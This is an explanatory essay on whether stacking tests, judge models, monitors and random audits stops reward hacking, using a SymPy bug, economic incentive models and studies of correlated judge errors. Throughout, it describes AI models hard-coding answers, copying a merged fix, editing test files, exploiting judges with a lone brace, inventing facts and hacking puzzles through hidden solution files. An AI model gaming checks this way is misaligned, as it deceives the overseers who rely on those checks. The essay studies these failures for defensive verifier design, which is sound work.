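# Does adding more verifiers make AI work genuinely good, or is something always left unchecked?

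## What are stacked verifiers, and what would it mean for them to converge?

A verifier is any procedure that accepts, rejects or scores an AI system's work. It may be a suite of automated tests, a rubric (a list of marking criteria), a second AI model acting as judge, a monitor that reads the log of what the system did, or a human reviewer. Developers use verifiers to measure how good a model is and to train it, where the score determines which behaviour the model will repeat. Stacking verifiers means putting the same piece of work through several of them and counting it as a success only if they all accept it.

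Developers stack verifiers because each one checks only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives everyday examples, such as user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and passing tests as a proxy for working code. A system can often score well on the proxy in a way its designers did not intend and would not accept, which is called reward hacking. People disagree about whether enough verifiers can stop reward hacking from earning high scores, and whether the work that still passes would then be good.

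### One bug, four verifiers

SymPy, a free Python library for symbolic mathematics, has a function called `nthroot_mod`. Given *a*, *n* and *p*, it looks for a whole number *x* whose *n*th power leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by *p*. A user reported that the function missed the solution *x* = 0 when *p* divides *a* exactly, and gave the example *a* = 17 × 17, *n* = 5, *p* = 17. The bug later became a task in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for testing coding agents, which are AI systems that read files, edit them and run commands on their own.

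Suppose the only verifier is one visible test that calls the function with those three numbers and checks for a zero. One agent adds the missing case for every *a* that *p* divides, while another adds a line that returns zero only for the inputs 289, 5 and 17. Both pass the test. The hard-coded line is an exploit, a specific way of passing a verifier without doing the task, and its acceptance is a false pass (called a "false positive" in most papers). A false pass can also happen without gaming, when an honest fix overlooks a case that the test doesn't check.

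Hidden tests with other numbers catch the hard-coded line, which does nothing for *a* = 49 and *p* = 7. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two kinds of tests that the benchmark hides from the agent. Some fail on the original code and pass once the bug is fixed. Regression tests pass on the original code and should still pass after the fix, so they catch a fix that breaks something else.

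Hidden tests can also cause the opposite error, wrongful rejection, as they did with this bug. SymPy's maintainers merged a change that addressed three issues. The task description mentions only one of them, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two. Its engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an OpenAI model had not solved consistently and found material faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because they reviewed only tasks the model had trouble with.

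A judge model that reads the code can catch problems that tests don't check for, such as a fix that looks up answers in a table of likely inputs or one that copies the same block into five places. But judges can be exploited too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites judge models that approved a response consisting of a single colon.

The remaining case is an agent that goes online, finds the fix SymPy merged, and pastes it in. The code passes the visible and hidden tests, and the judge has no grounds to reject it, because the maintainers wrote it. Only the log of the agent's actions shows that it copied the fix. For this reason, the Qwen team, which develops the Qwen models, added a monitor of agents' actions to test-based training in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). Whether the copied fix counts as a false pass depends on whose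 standard applies. A user who wants the function to work may be happy with it, but a developer who wants to train a model to debug has rewarded the model for looking up the answer.

Even with all four verifiers, some quality dimensions (ways in which work can be better or worse) remain unchecked, meaning that no verifier in use responds to them. For example, the fix might make the function slower on large inputs, or the person who reported the bug might also have wanted the fix to cover the related cases that the maintainers later fixed.

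When every verifier must accept, adding another can shrink the set of accepted work or leave it unchanged, but can't enlarge it. For a fixed set of submissions, this means that false passes can't increase and wrongful rejections can't decrease. These limits may not hold during training, because training changes the submissions.

### How a false pass enters training

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, a verifier scores them, and the training procedure makes the high-scoring attempts more likely next time. A common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others in its group:

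$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)+\epsilon}$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the score of attempt *i* (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), *G* is the number of attempts, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes the model more likely to produce attempts with a positive *A<sub>i</sub>* and less likely to produce those with a negative one.

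Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the SymPy task, with its over-wide hidden tests and no monitor. One copies the merged fix and passes. The other seven fail, though some correctly fix the bug as described. The copy gets about +2.65, and every other attempt, including the correct fixes, gets about −0.38. The formula doesn't account for how an attempt earned its score, so GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, as Gupta and Joshi note. A false pass therefore does more harm in training than in a one-off exam, because training rewards the bad work that the verifier missed. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a paper on testing verifiers before training, ties reward hacking more closely to false passes than to wrongful rejections because false passes mark out regions where a model can collect full reward without solving anything.

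How much harm follows depends on the kind of error. Write ρ⁺ for the rate at which a verifier passes bad work and ρ⁻ for the rate at which it rejects good work. If errors strike at random, good work earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and bad work earns ρ⁺, so the advantage of doing good work is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives that the model learns when *J* is above zero, drifts when it is zero, and produces more and more bad work when it is below zero, until bad work dominates. A fairly inaccurate verifier can therefore still help a model learn, provided its errors are random.

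Many verifier errors are repeatable. A wrong program that passes a weak test passes it every time, and a model can learn to produce such programs. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers rigged a verifier for arithmetic tasks to accept wrong answers containing the trigger word "python". The trained model ended at 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier. A trigger that worked only half the time didn't do this damage, because the model gained too little by using it.

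A leak in the verifier need not teach a model to cheat. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on short Python exercises in two ways: with the exercises' original tests, about three per task, and with a replacement set of about a hundred. The smaller test set rewarded some bad code, and in the main model about 48% of the rewarded false passes were real bugs. Yet the two versions of that model finished only 0.20 percentage points apart on a held-out check, which measures the work but never guides training. The share of false passes also did not grow during training. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, so the result is weak evidence about large agents with a shell and a web connection.

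### Goodhart's law

The general principle behind these cases carries the name of Charles Goodhart, a British economist who wrote in 1975 about monetary policy. Its usual wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, tie the size of the effect to optimisation pressure, meaning how hard training or search pushes towards whatever scores well. They separate four mechanisms:

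- Regressional: the score equals true quality plus some noise, so picking the highest scores also picks the luckiest.
- Extremal: the score tracks quality over the ordinary range and stops doing so at the extremes. Tests that sort human patches well may sort badly among the oddest of ten thousand machine-made ones.
- Causal: someone changes the score by a route that leaves quality where it was, as when a teacher alters the grades.
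- Adversarial: an agent with different aims works on the measure itself, for instance by editing the test file.

The regressional effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure, but it is mild, because the selected work is still better than average even though it is worse than its score suggests. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment (2024)* shows that the problem can be more serious, depending on how the gap between score and quality is distributed. If the gap is normally distributed, only a weak form of the law holds. If the gap has a heavy enough tail, with rare but enormous errors, then among the very top scorers a higher score goes with lower quality.

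An exploit is an error of this kind, because it earns full marks for no work. Hardening means changing a verifier or its environment so that known exploits no longer pass, which amounts to cutting off the tail. Goodhart's law alone therefore does not settle whether stacking works, because the answer depends on how much of the tail developers can remove and whether stronger models keep finding more of it. The question about stronger models is fairly new in practice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) set the adversarial mechanism aside because the models in its experiments were too weak to attempt it.

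### The two views

On the optimistic view, each added verifier makes faking harder. The hard-coded line is easy to write, but a fake that also has to survive unseen inputs, a reader of the code and an audit of the log takes ingenuity. At some point, fixing the bug becomes the easiest way to pass. People who harden benchmarks tend to take this view. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) set one AI model to attack verifiers and another to patch them. On KernelBench, a set of tasks in writing fast code for graphics chips, the success rate of publicly reported exploits fell from 62% to zero. They want benchmark maintainers to make this a routine step, but they also say that the loop can only patch what its attacker finds.

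On the pessimistic view, the list of things that make work good has no end, so a finite stack of verifiers always misses some of them, and a stronger model will be better at finding what it misses. The Qwen team hold that no fixed reward function stays effective as models improve, even though their own monitor cut successful cheating to under 1% of attempts. Rogero likewise finds no remedy yet that is robust to rapidly growing capabilities. For theory, the Qwen team rely on *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022), which calls a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy score can never lower the expected true score. The paper proves that, across all possible randomised behaviours, this holds only if one of the two scores is constant. The Qwen team take this to mean that reward hacking is inevitable, but the result is narrower. It shows that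 some change in behaviour would raise the proxy score and lower the true one, not that training will find that change, and for finite sets of behaviours unhackable pairs always exist.

The camps agree more than they seem to. The Qwen team object to a fixed verifier and want one that developers keep rebuilding, and the hardeners rebuild theirs after every attack. Their real disagreement is over whether the rebuilding ever ends.

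### Three meanings of "converge"

"The verifiers converge" can mean at least three things:

- Known exploits stay blocked. Everything on a list of past tricks fails, and goes on failing after later patches.
- No exploit is findable by an optimiser of a given strength, where strength covers the model, the number of attempts and what it knows about the verifier.
- The accepted work is good by the user's own standard.

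Each of the three also needs the condition that good work still gets through, because a verifier that rejects everything would satisfy them all. Zhong and colleagues report that their raw KernelBench defences ended up blocking every honest solution as well as every attack, until a further repair relaxed them.

The usual measure for the first two meanings is the attack success rate, the percentage of deliberate attempts to pass without doing the task that succeed. A rate of zero on known exploits is weak evidence that attackers can't find others. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) hardened KernelBench verifiers until two of three strong models had a success rate of zero, with or without known exploits as hints. When the same two models could read the verifier's source code, 63% and 81% of their attempts succeeded.

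Zhong and colleagues report no successful attacks without hints, but each of the two models made only 49 attempts. If the attempts were independent, zero successes in 49 is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate of up to about 6%. A training run can include many thousands of attempts, so an exploit that turns up once in a hundred attempts would probably appear within the first three hundred and earn reward from then on.

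Getting from blocked exploits to good work is harder still, because much bad work involves no exploit. The buggy programs that Zhang's thin tests rewarded look like honest attempts. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits the successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. For 9.4% of the tasks, the fault that human reviewers picked most often was low-coverage tests, which an incomplete fix could pass without any cheating.

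The attack success rate also depends on a verifier. Zeng and colleagues count an attack as successful only if a judge model confirms that the attempt was a hack, so the rate leaves out any flaw the judge does not detect. In the SymPy case, a stack could permanently block the hard-coded line, the edited test file and the copied patch, and still accept a fix that returns zero when it should but takes a minute to run. Somebody would have to time the function or ask the person who uses it to discover that it is slow.

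## When does honest work become cheaper than faking it?

The optimistic view depends on how much effort it takes to fake good work. A fake is any output that passes without being good work, whether through trickery or skimping, and the effort is whatever the model has to spend to produce it, such as tokens, computing time or failed attempts. An extra verifier can't enlarge the set of passing outputs, so it can make the easiest fake harder to produce but never easier. If developers keep adding verifiers until faking takes more effort than honest work, a system that looks for the easiest way to pass should do the honest work.

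In symbols, let *P<sub>k</sub>* be the set of outputs that pass the first *k* verifiers, and *c*(*y*) the cost of output *y*. The cheapest fake and the cheapest good output cost

$$F_k = \min_{y \in P_k,\; y \text{ bad}} c(y) \qquad\qquad H_k = \min_{y \in P_k,\; y \text{ good}} c(y)$$

Honest work is cheaper than faking it once *F<sub>k</sub>* is greater than *H<sub>k</sub>*. This may never happen, because *F<sub>k</sub>* can keep rising and still stay below a fixed *H<sub>k</sub>*. In the invented figures below, honest work always costs 10 units. In case A, each new verifier doubles the cost of the cheapest fake. In case B, the second verifier adds 4 units to that cost, and each later one adds half as much as the one before.

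| Verifiers | Honest work | Cheapest fake, case A | Cheapest fake, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 16 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 512 | 8.98 |

With four verifiers, a fake costs 8 units in both cases. Adding a fifth makes honest work cheaper than faking it in case A. In case B, the cost of faking keeps rising but never reaches 9. A developer who knows only that the cost of faking has risen can't tell which case applies. It is more useful to know whether each new verifier raises that cost by more or less than the one before.

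Case B can arise without a clever exploit. Suppose no verifier times the SymPy function, and making the fix fast takes 1 of the 10 units of work. A slow but otherwise honest fix then passes with 9 units, however many other verifiers developers add. In general, if doing well on an unchecked dimension takes *d* units of work, then *F<sub>k</sub>* is at most *H<sub>k</sub>* − *d*, and complete work is never the easiest way to pass. The stack may still make the hard-coded line and the edited test file more work than an honest fix. But work can still be adequate on every check and poor somewhere else, and how much that matters depends on what the missing unit of work was worth to the user.

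### When honest work is impossible or very hard

If nobody can do a task honestly, faking it will always be easier. The files might be missing, or the tests might require something the description leaves out, as the hidden SymPy tests did. Adding verifiers to such a task only selects for better fakes.

Models also tend to cheat more when tasks are merely hard. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, had five language models play Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle. The models had access to a file system containing a hidden solution file and the game's source code, which had a bug they could exploit. As the researchers made the puzzles harder, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, the hacking rate rose steadily for most models and games. An explicit ban on hacking lowered the rate in all five models but didn't bring it to zero.

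Training also reinforces a fake far more strongly on a problem the model rarely solves than on an easy one. The copied SymPy fix received its large advantage under GRPO because it was the only pass among eight attempts. If seven of the eight had passed, each pass would have received only about +0.38. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, saw this effect when they trained a small model on maths problems with a judge model as the only source of reward. They compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty. The model learned to exploit the judge only on the hard problems in seven pairs, and only on the easy problems in none.

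### Checks that cost the faker more

A verifier also has to add more effort to faking than to honest work. If each verifier adds 2 units of effort to both, faking stays easier by the same amount. The economist Michael Spence identified this condition in a model of hiring.

In *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), employers can see an applicant's education but not their productivity. One group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and the other is worth 2. Reaching education level *y* costs the less productive group *y* and the more productive group *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a required level *y*\* and 1 to everyone else.

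A less productive worker gets 1 without the education and 2 − *y*\* with it, so they skip it whenever *y*\* is above 1. A more productive worker gets 2 − *y*\*/2 with it, so they acquire it whenever *y*\* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups. If education cost both groups *y*, both would acquire it when the requirement was below 1 and skip it when the requirement was above 1, so no requirement could separate them.

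The same condition applies to verifiers, except that the designer faces one model that can pass by doing the work or by faking it, rather than two kinds of worker. Testing a function on fresh random inputs adds no work for an honest programmer but defeats a table of memorised answers. Asking for a written explanation of the fix is a weaker check, because a language model can explain a bad fix fluently about as easily as a good one. In Spence's model, raising the requirement within the range that works costs the productive group more without separating the groups any better, and above 2 even the productive group stops trying to meet it.

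*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests checks that do not meet this condition. The researchers trained small models against two reward models, which are AI models that score responses for quality. Neither could check facts. One gave higher scores to confident, specific answers. Models trained on it invented details about nonexistent laws, novels and towns in 97% to 100% of probes, compared with 83% and 95% before training. The other gave higher scores to responses that looked diligent. Models trained on it left 67% and 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up. An invented detail is no harder for a language model to produce than a true one, so rewarding detail did not encourage accuracy.

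### One fake for each check

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, make the argument about effort more exact. Their main example is a teacher who sees a test score and a homework score and wants students to study. Suppose an hour of studying raises both scores by 2 points. An hour of cheating on the test raises only the test score, by 3 points, and an hour of copying homework answers raises only the homework score, also by 3.

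Cheating is the faster way to raise either score alone. To match one hour of studying on both, however, a student needs 40 minutes of each kind of cheating, or 80 minutes in total. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the teacher can then weight the two scores so that a student does best by spending all the available time on studying. If an hour of studying adds *a* points to a score and an hour of the matching cheat adds *b*, the condition is

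$$\frac{a_{\text{test}}}{b_{\text{test}}} + \frac{a_{\text{homework}}}{b_{\text{homework}}} \ge 1$$

Here the sum is 2/3 + 2/3, or about 1.33. If each cheat added 5 points an hour, the sum would be 0.8, and no grading scheme that rewards higher scores could get students to spend all their time studying. The general theorem covers any number of activities and scores. An evaluator can get someone to put all their effort into one activity exactly when no mix of other activities does at least as well on every score with less total effort. If any rule that rewards higher scores can do this, a weighted sum of the scores can too.

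The theorem explains how a stack can succeed even though each of its verifiers is easier to fake than to satisfy honestly. In the example, an hour of studying earns 2 points on every item, while an hour of cheating earns 5 points on only one. Adding an oral exam with the same rates and its own separate cheat raises the sum from 0.8 to 1.2, so studying becomes the better choice. The arithmetic is similar if students must instead reach a pass mark of 10 on every item, which is closer to how a stack works. Studying takes 5 hours however many items there are, while cheating takes 2 hours per item, so cheating is faster with two items and slower with three.

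Adding verifiers can make honest work easier than faking it only if each new check requires a new fake. Suppose an hour of studying raises a student's score on each of three exams by 2 points, while an hour with a stolen answer key raises each by 5. The student can then replace an hour of studying with 24 minutes of cheating, and adding a fourth exam that the key also covers doesn't change that. In the same way, one fake can fool several verifiers if they make the same errors.

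Kleinberg and Raghavan assume a student who always finds the best use of their time and a teacher who knows how much each activity raises each score. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes part of this by modelling pass/fail rules, a wider range of costs, and people who don't fully know the rule used to judge them. Kleinberg and Raghavan think keeping the rule secret won't work for long, because people can work it out from its decisions.

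### Random audits

Developers can also make faking dearer by punishing it. The economist Gary Becker argued that a person commits an offence when its expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. In Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, the expected utility of an offence is

$$EU = p\,U(Y - f) + (1 - p)\,U(Y)$$

where *Y* is the gain, *p* the probability of conviction, *f* the punishment and *U* the value the offender places on each outcome.

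Suppose passing a task earns 10 units. Honest work costs 6 and leaves 4, while a fake costs 1 and leaves 9. If auditors check a random share *p* of passing work and impose a fine of *f* units for every fake they find, a fake earns 9 − *pf* on average, so honest work is the better choice once *pf* is above 5. If the only penalty is losing the 10 units, auditors have to check more than half of all passing work. If they check one piece in twenty, the fine has to be above 100 units, or above 125 if they recognise only 80% of the fakes they check.

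If an offender is indifferent to risk, only the expected fine *pf* matters, so an authority could save money by auditing very rarely and punishing very hard. Wang and colleagues tested this in training. Each audit replaced the reward model's score with the average score of two larger reward models, and fined the response if the original score had overrated it by more than a set tolerance. They kept the expected fine the same in every condition, and had two other AI models compare the resulting responses with responses from before the training.

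| Share audited | Size of fine | Win rate over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Frequent audits with small fines beat rare audits with large ones, which barely improved on no audits. Wang and colleagues partly attribute the difference to how training works. A rare, enormous fine lets a few responses dominate an update, which makes the signal noisy. Frequent audits also bring more of the better scores into training, but these seem to explain only a little of the gain, since a 5% audit without fines raised the win rate by 1.4 points. The models had between 1 and 2 billion parameters, and the larger reward models stood in for true quality, so the result may not carry over to agents that write software.

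Audits also supply information that a verifier's own record can't. When a verifier accepts both a correct kind of program and a fake kind, swapping the two would leave every pass and fail in the training record unchanged. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses this to prove that no method relying on the record alone can be guaranteed to reduce fakes without also reducing correct work. An audit can tell the two apart because it reveals whether some accepted answers are correct. When Moya, Thornley and Lin added a correction based on such audits, their test models produced fewer fakes and more correct answers.

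Somebody has to keep auditing, though, and the incentive to audit weakens as faking becomes rarer. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies Becker's model to two AI models, a solver and an auditor that learns when to check the solver's work. If the auditor earns 10 units for catching a fake and loses 1 for each audit, auditing is worthwhile only while more than a tenth of the work is fake. Below that, the auditor learns to stop checking, and the solver again gains by faking. Harsher penalties for the solver make this problem worse because they leave the auditor fewer fakes to catch. Agarwal and colleagues respond by adjusting both models' rewards as training proceeds. A developer could also fix the audit rate in advance and accept that most audits will find nothing.

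### A model can only learn the fakes it finds

Spence's workers and Becker's offenders know their options and compare them, whereas a model in training tries things and the training procedure reinforces whatever passes. The difficulty of faking therefore includes how hard it is for the model to find a fake that passes, which can matter far more than how hard the fake is to carry out.

Lyu and colleagues' experiment shows that a model may not learn to fake answers even when faking is very easy. Some judge models accept a lone opening brace as a correct answer to a maths problem. Yet only 19 of 174,760 responses from the starting model fell into any of 14 known families of such tricks, and 300 steps of training in three control runs did not lead the model to exploit any of them. When the researchers planted each trick in between 0.3% and 4% of the examples in the model's earlier fine-tuning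 data, the model exploited a trick in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems.

They could predict which trick it would exploit first by multiplying two rates:

$$\text{exposure} = \text{how often the model produces the trick} \times \text{how often the judge accepts it}$$

Suppose the judge accepts trick A 90% of the time and the model produces it once in a thousand responses, while the judge accepts trick B 60% of the time and the model produces it five times in a thousand. Trick B's exposure, meaning how often it is both produced and accepted, is more than three times as high, so the model should exploit it first even though the judge is better at rejecting it. In all 12 runs with exploitation, the trick the model exploited first had the highest exposure, but it had the highest acceptance rate in only six.

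A flaw in a verifier may do no harm for a long time if the model almost never stumbles on it. But the time before a trick took hold was roughly inversely proportional to its exposure, so hardening the verifier enough to halve the acceptance rate would about double the wait without removing the danger. In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one trick completely, as a patch would, and the model exploited a different one each time.

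Models more easily find exploits that resemble ordinary good work. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares judges with different biases, which are features they reward for the wrong reasons. Models began exploiting these biases anywhere from step 68 to step 478. Exploitation began later when the feature was less connected with real success on the task early in training, because the model had to explore more to find it.

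A model also needs to discover an exploit only once. Roth and colleagues let three models play ten games of Wordle in a row with a memory of the earlier games. The models often needed several games to find the hidden solution file, but after the first hack they almost always hacked again. Suppose an exploit takes 1,000 units of effort to find and 1 unit to use, while honest work takes 10 units per task. Honest work takes less total effort for up to 111 tasks, and the exploit takes less from the 112th onwards. Over a whole training run, an exploit that works across tasks can save enough effort to make up for a very long search, but one that works on only one task usually can't.

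Moya and colleagues show that fakes influence training in proportion to their share of accepted work. As that share grows, their influence tends to grow too, which can increase the share further. This tendency can reverse if learning to do correct work also moves the model away from the fakes. An early patch, made while fakes are still rare, has less to undo.

### A system of appeals and audits

A design that appeared in August 2026 tries to meet many of these conditions at once, and it resembles a court system:

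- The verifier keeps an archive of past exploits and tests for them. The model carries over only what earlier training left in its weights, so a successful fake has to be new.
- Several verifiers with different training histories judge the work, and the system may pick them at random, so the model can't settle on one verifier's blind spots.
- A model that finds a task impossible, or a verifier wrong, can appeal. It has to attach evidence that others can check, such as proof that a file is missing.
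- After each task the model confesses any shortcuts it took. It earns reward for an accurate confession separately from its reward for the task.
- Auditors recheck a random sample of the cases in which the verifier and the confession agree that nothing went wrong.

When a task is impossible, the model can appeal instead of faking a result. To discourage frivolous appeals, the system requires the model to state how likely its appeal is to succeed and penalises the squared error of that estimate. A model that claims 90% confidence in an appeal that fails loses 0.81, while one that claims 10% loses 0.01. Developers would also plant impossible tasks to check that the model appeals when it should.

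Each part of the design has risks. If the reward for confessing leaks into the reward for the task, the model may learn to cheat so that it has something to confess. A verifier rewarded for finding faults may start to fail good work over trivial details, which makes honest work harder as well as faking. The most senior verifier can also be wrong, and only people oversee it. The design is speculative, so the case for it rests mostly on evidence about its parts, such as Wang and colleagues' results on frequent audits.

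Even a design like this may fail against a strong enough optimiser, partly because an agent can do so many things. With ten options at every step, there are 10<sup>10</sup> possible courses of action after ten steps and 10<sup>100</sup> after a hundred. People can examine only a tiny fraction of them, while each generation of models searches more widely. An automated attacker and verifier that improve together might keep pace with the search. However, the number of possible courses of action doesn't determine how much effort the easiest fake takes. The lone brace was available to Lyu and colleagues' model from the start, but the model did not learn to use it without the planted examples.

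The other reason is a shortage of information, which better search doesn't fix. A model in training can collect as many verdicts from its verifiers as its developers have the computing power to produce. But the verifiers' information about what people want comes from a limited number of instructions, examples and human judgements. Making the verifier as powerful as the model doesn't add to that information, and in ambiguous cases there may be no settled answer to learn. Moya and colleagues' proof covers a simple version of the problem, in which more verdicts from the same verifier never reveal which accepted answers are wrong. The main hope is that verifiers can generalise well from few human judgements, just as language models already infer much of what people leave unsaid in ordinary requests.

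Neither reason lets developers predict when faking will become easier than honest work, because a more capable model both debugs and finds exploits faster. Stacking verifiers keeps working as long as the effort needed for honest work falls at least as quickly as the effort needed to fake it. This is hardest to achieve on tasks at the edge of a model's ability, where the model may be unable to solve the task honestly but may have already learned an exploit from an easier one.

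## Do several verifiers catch what one misses?

Several verifiers can catch much more than one if their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by another any more likely. Suppose three verifiers each pass 10% of bad work, and all three must accept. If their errors are independent, only 10% × 10% × 10%, or 0.1%, of bad work gets past all three.

Now suppose they share a blind spot, a kind of bad work that none of them can detect, and 5% of bad work falls into it. All of that 5% passes and almost nothing else does, so about fifty times as much bad work gets through. A developer who tested the verifiers one at a time would measure the same 10% in both cases. In general, if each verifier passes a share *p* of bad work, a share *b* lies in the blind spot, and errors outside it are independent, the share that passes *k* verifiers is

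$$b + (1-b)\left(\frac{p-b}{1-b}\right)^k$$

| Verifiers | Bad work passed, independent errors | Bad work passed, 5% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.26% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.00% |

A model in training also gets many tries. At a false-pass rate of 0.1%, a thousand independent bad attempts produce at least one false pass with probability 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%. Two more independent verifiers would cut that to about 1%, and each further one would offset a tenfold increase in attempts. Enough independent verifiers can therefore keep false passes unlikely even over many attempts. With the shared blind spot, 14 bad attempts are enough for a better than even chance of a false pass, and adding verifiers with the same blind spot doesn't help. The case for adding verifiers thus depends heavily on how independent real verifiers' errors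 are.

### Programs that fail together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently.

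Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. If they had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight versions failed.

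Some of the shared faults were misunderstandings. Four versions compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when numbers have limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. As one explanation, Knight and Leveson suggest that ordinary testing removes the one-off mistakes and leaves the common misconceptions. If so, hardening a verifier against easily found exploits may leave it with errors that other verifiers are more likely to share.

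A second program still helped a great deal. By Knight and Leveson's counts, a version chosen at random failed on about 702 tests in a million, while a random pair failed together on about 13. That is a 54-fold improvement, but it would have been about 1,900-fold if the versions had failed independently. Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had misdescribed it.

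Independence is also hard to establish by testing. To show with 95% confidence that a stack of verifiers passes no more than 0.001% of bad work, a developer would have to run about 300,000 bad submissions through it without a single false pass. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* similarly argues that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

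### How alike language models err

Writing several versions of a program used to cost several times as much as writing one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with the method again now that language models write code cheaply. Developers can also buy judgments from several companies' models, hoping that differently trained models make different mistakes.

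In an early test, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) combined several reward models into an ensemble and trained language models against the combined score. Ensembles reduced reward hacking, and they worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Some reward hacking remained because all the reward models made similar errors on some kinds of response.

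*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured the overlap on a much larger scale. One of its datasets holds 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong options at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so replacing every judge with a better one may make the judges less independent.

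Similar errors also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, those less accurate than the grading model scored too high, because their wrong answers counted as correct whenever the grading model had made the same mistake.

How much is a panel of such judges worth? Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, answers with a formula from survey statistics. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel carries as much information as

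$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

independent judges. Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

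When every verifier must accept an answer, the cases where all the judges agree matter most. The nine judges gave a unanimous answer for 319 pairs, and 29 of those answers, or 9.1%, were wrong. Kohli calculates that the figure would have been about 0.02% if the judges' errors were independent. Keeping only the best judge from each family didn't restore independence, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Some answers counted as wrong may be reasonable responses to ambiguous questions, but even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only about 2.7 independent judges.

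The problem persists in newer models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language-model judges with decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing any text. Despite the difference in design, when one decision model was confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For a second decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

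Passing a decision model's uncertain cases to a language model therefore gained little, beating the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points even with ideal settings. Part of the overlap in the judges' errors may come from the human labels, since judges that all mark more strictly than the human raters will be counted as wrong on the same cases. For a developer who wants verdicts that match those raters, though, the overlap still limits how much another judge can help.

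### Tests and judges look at different things

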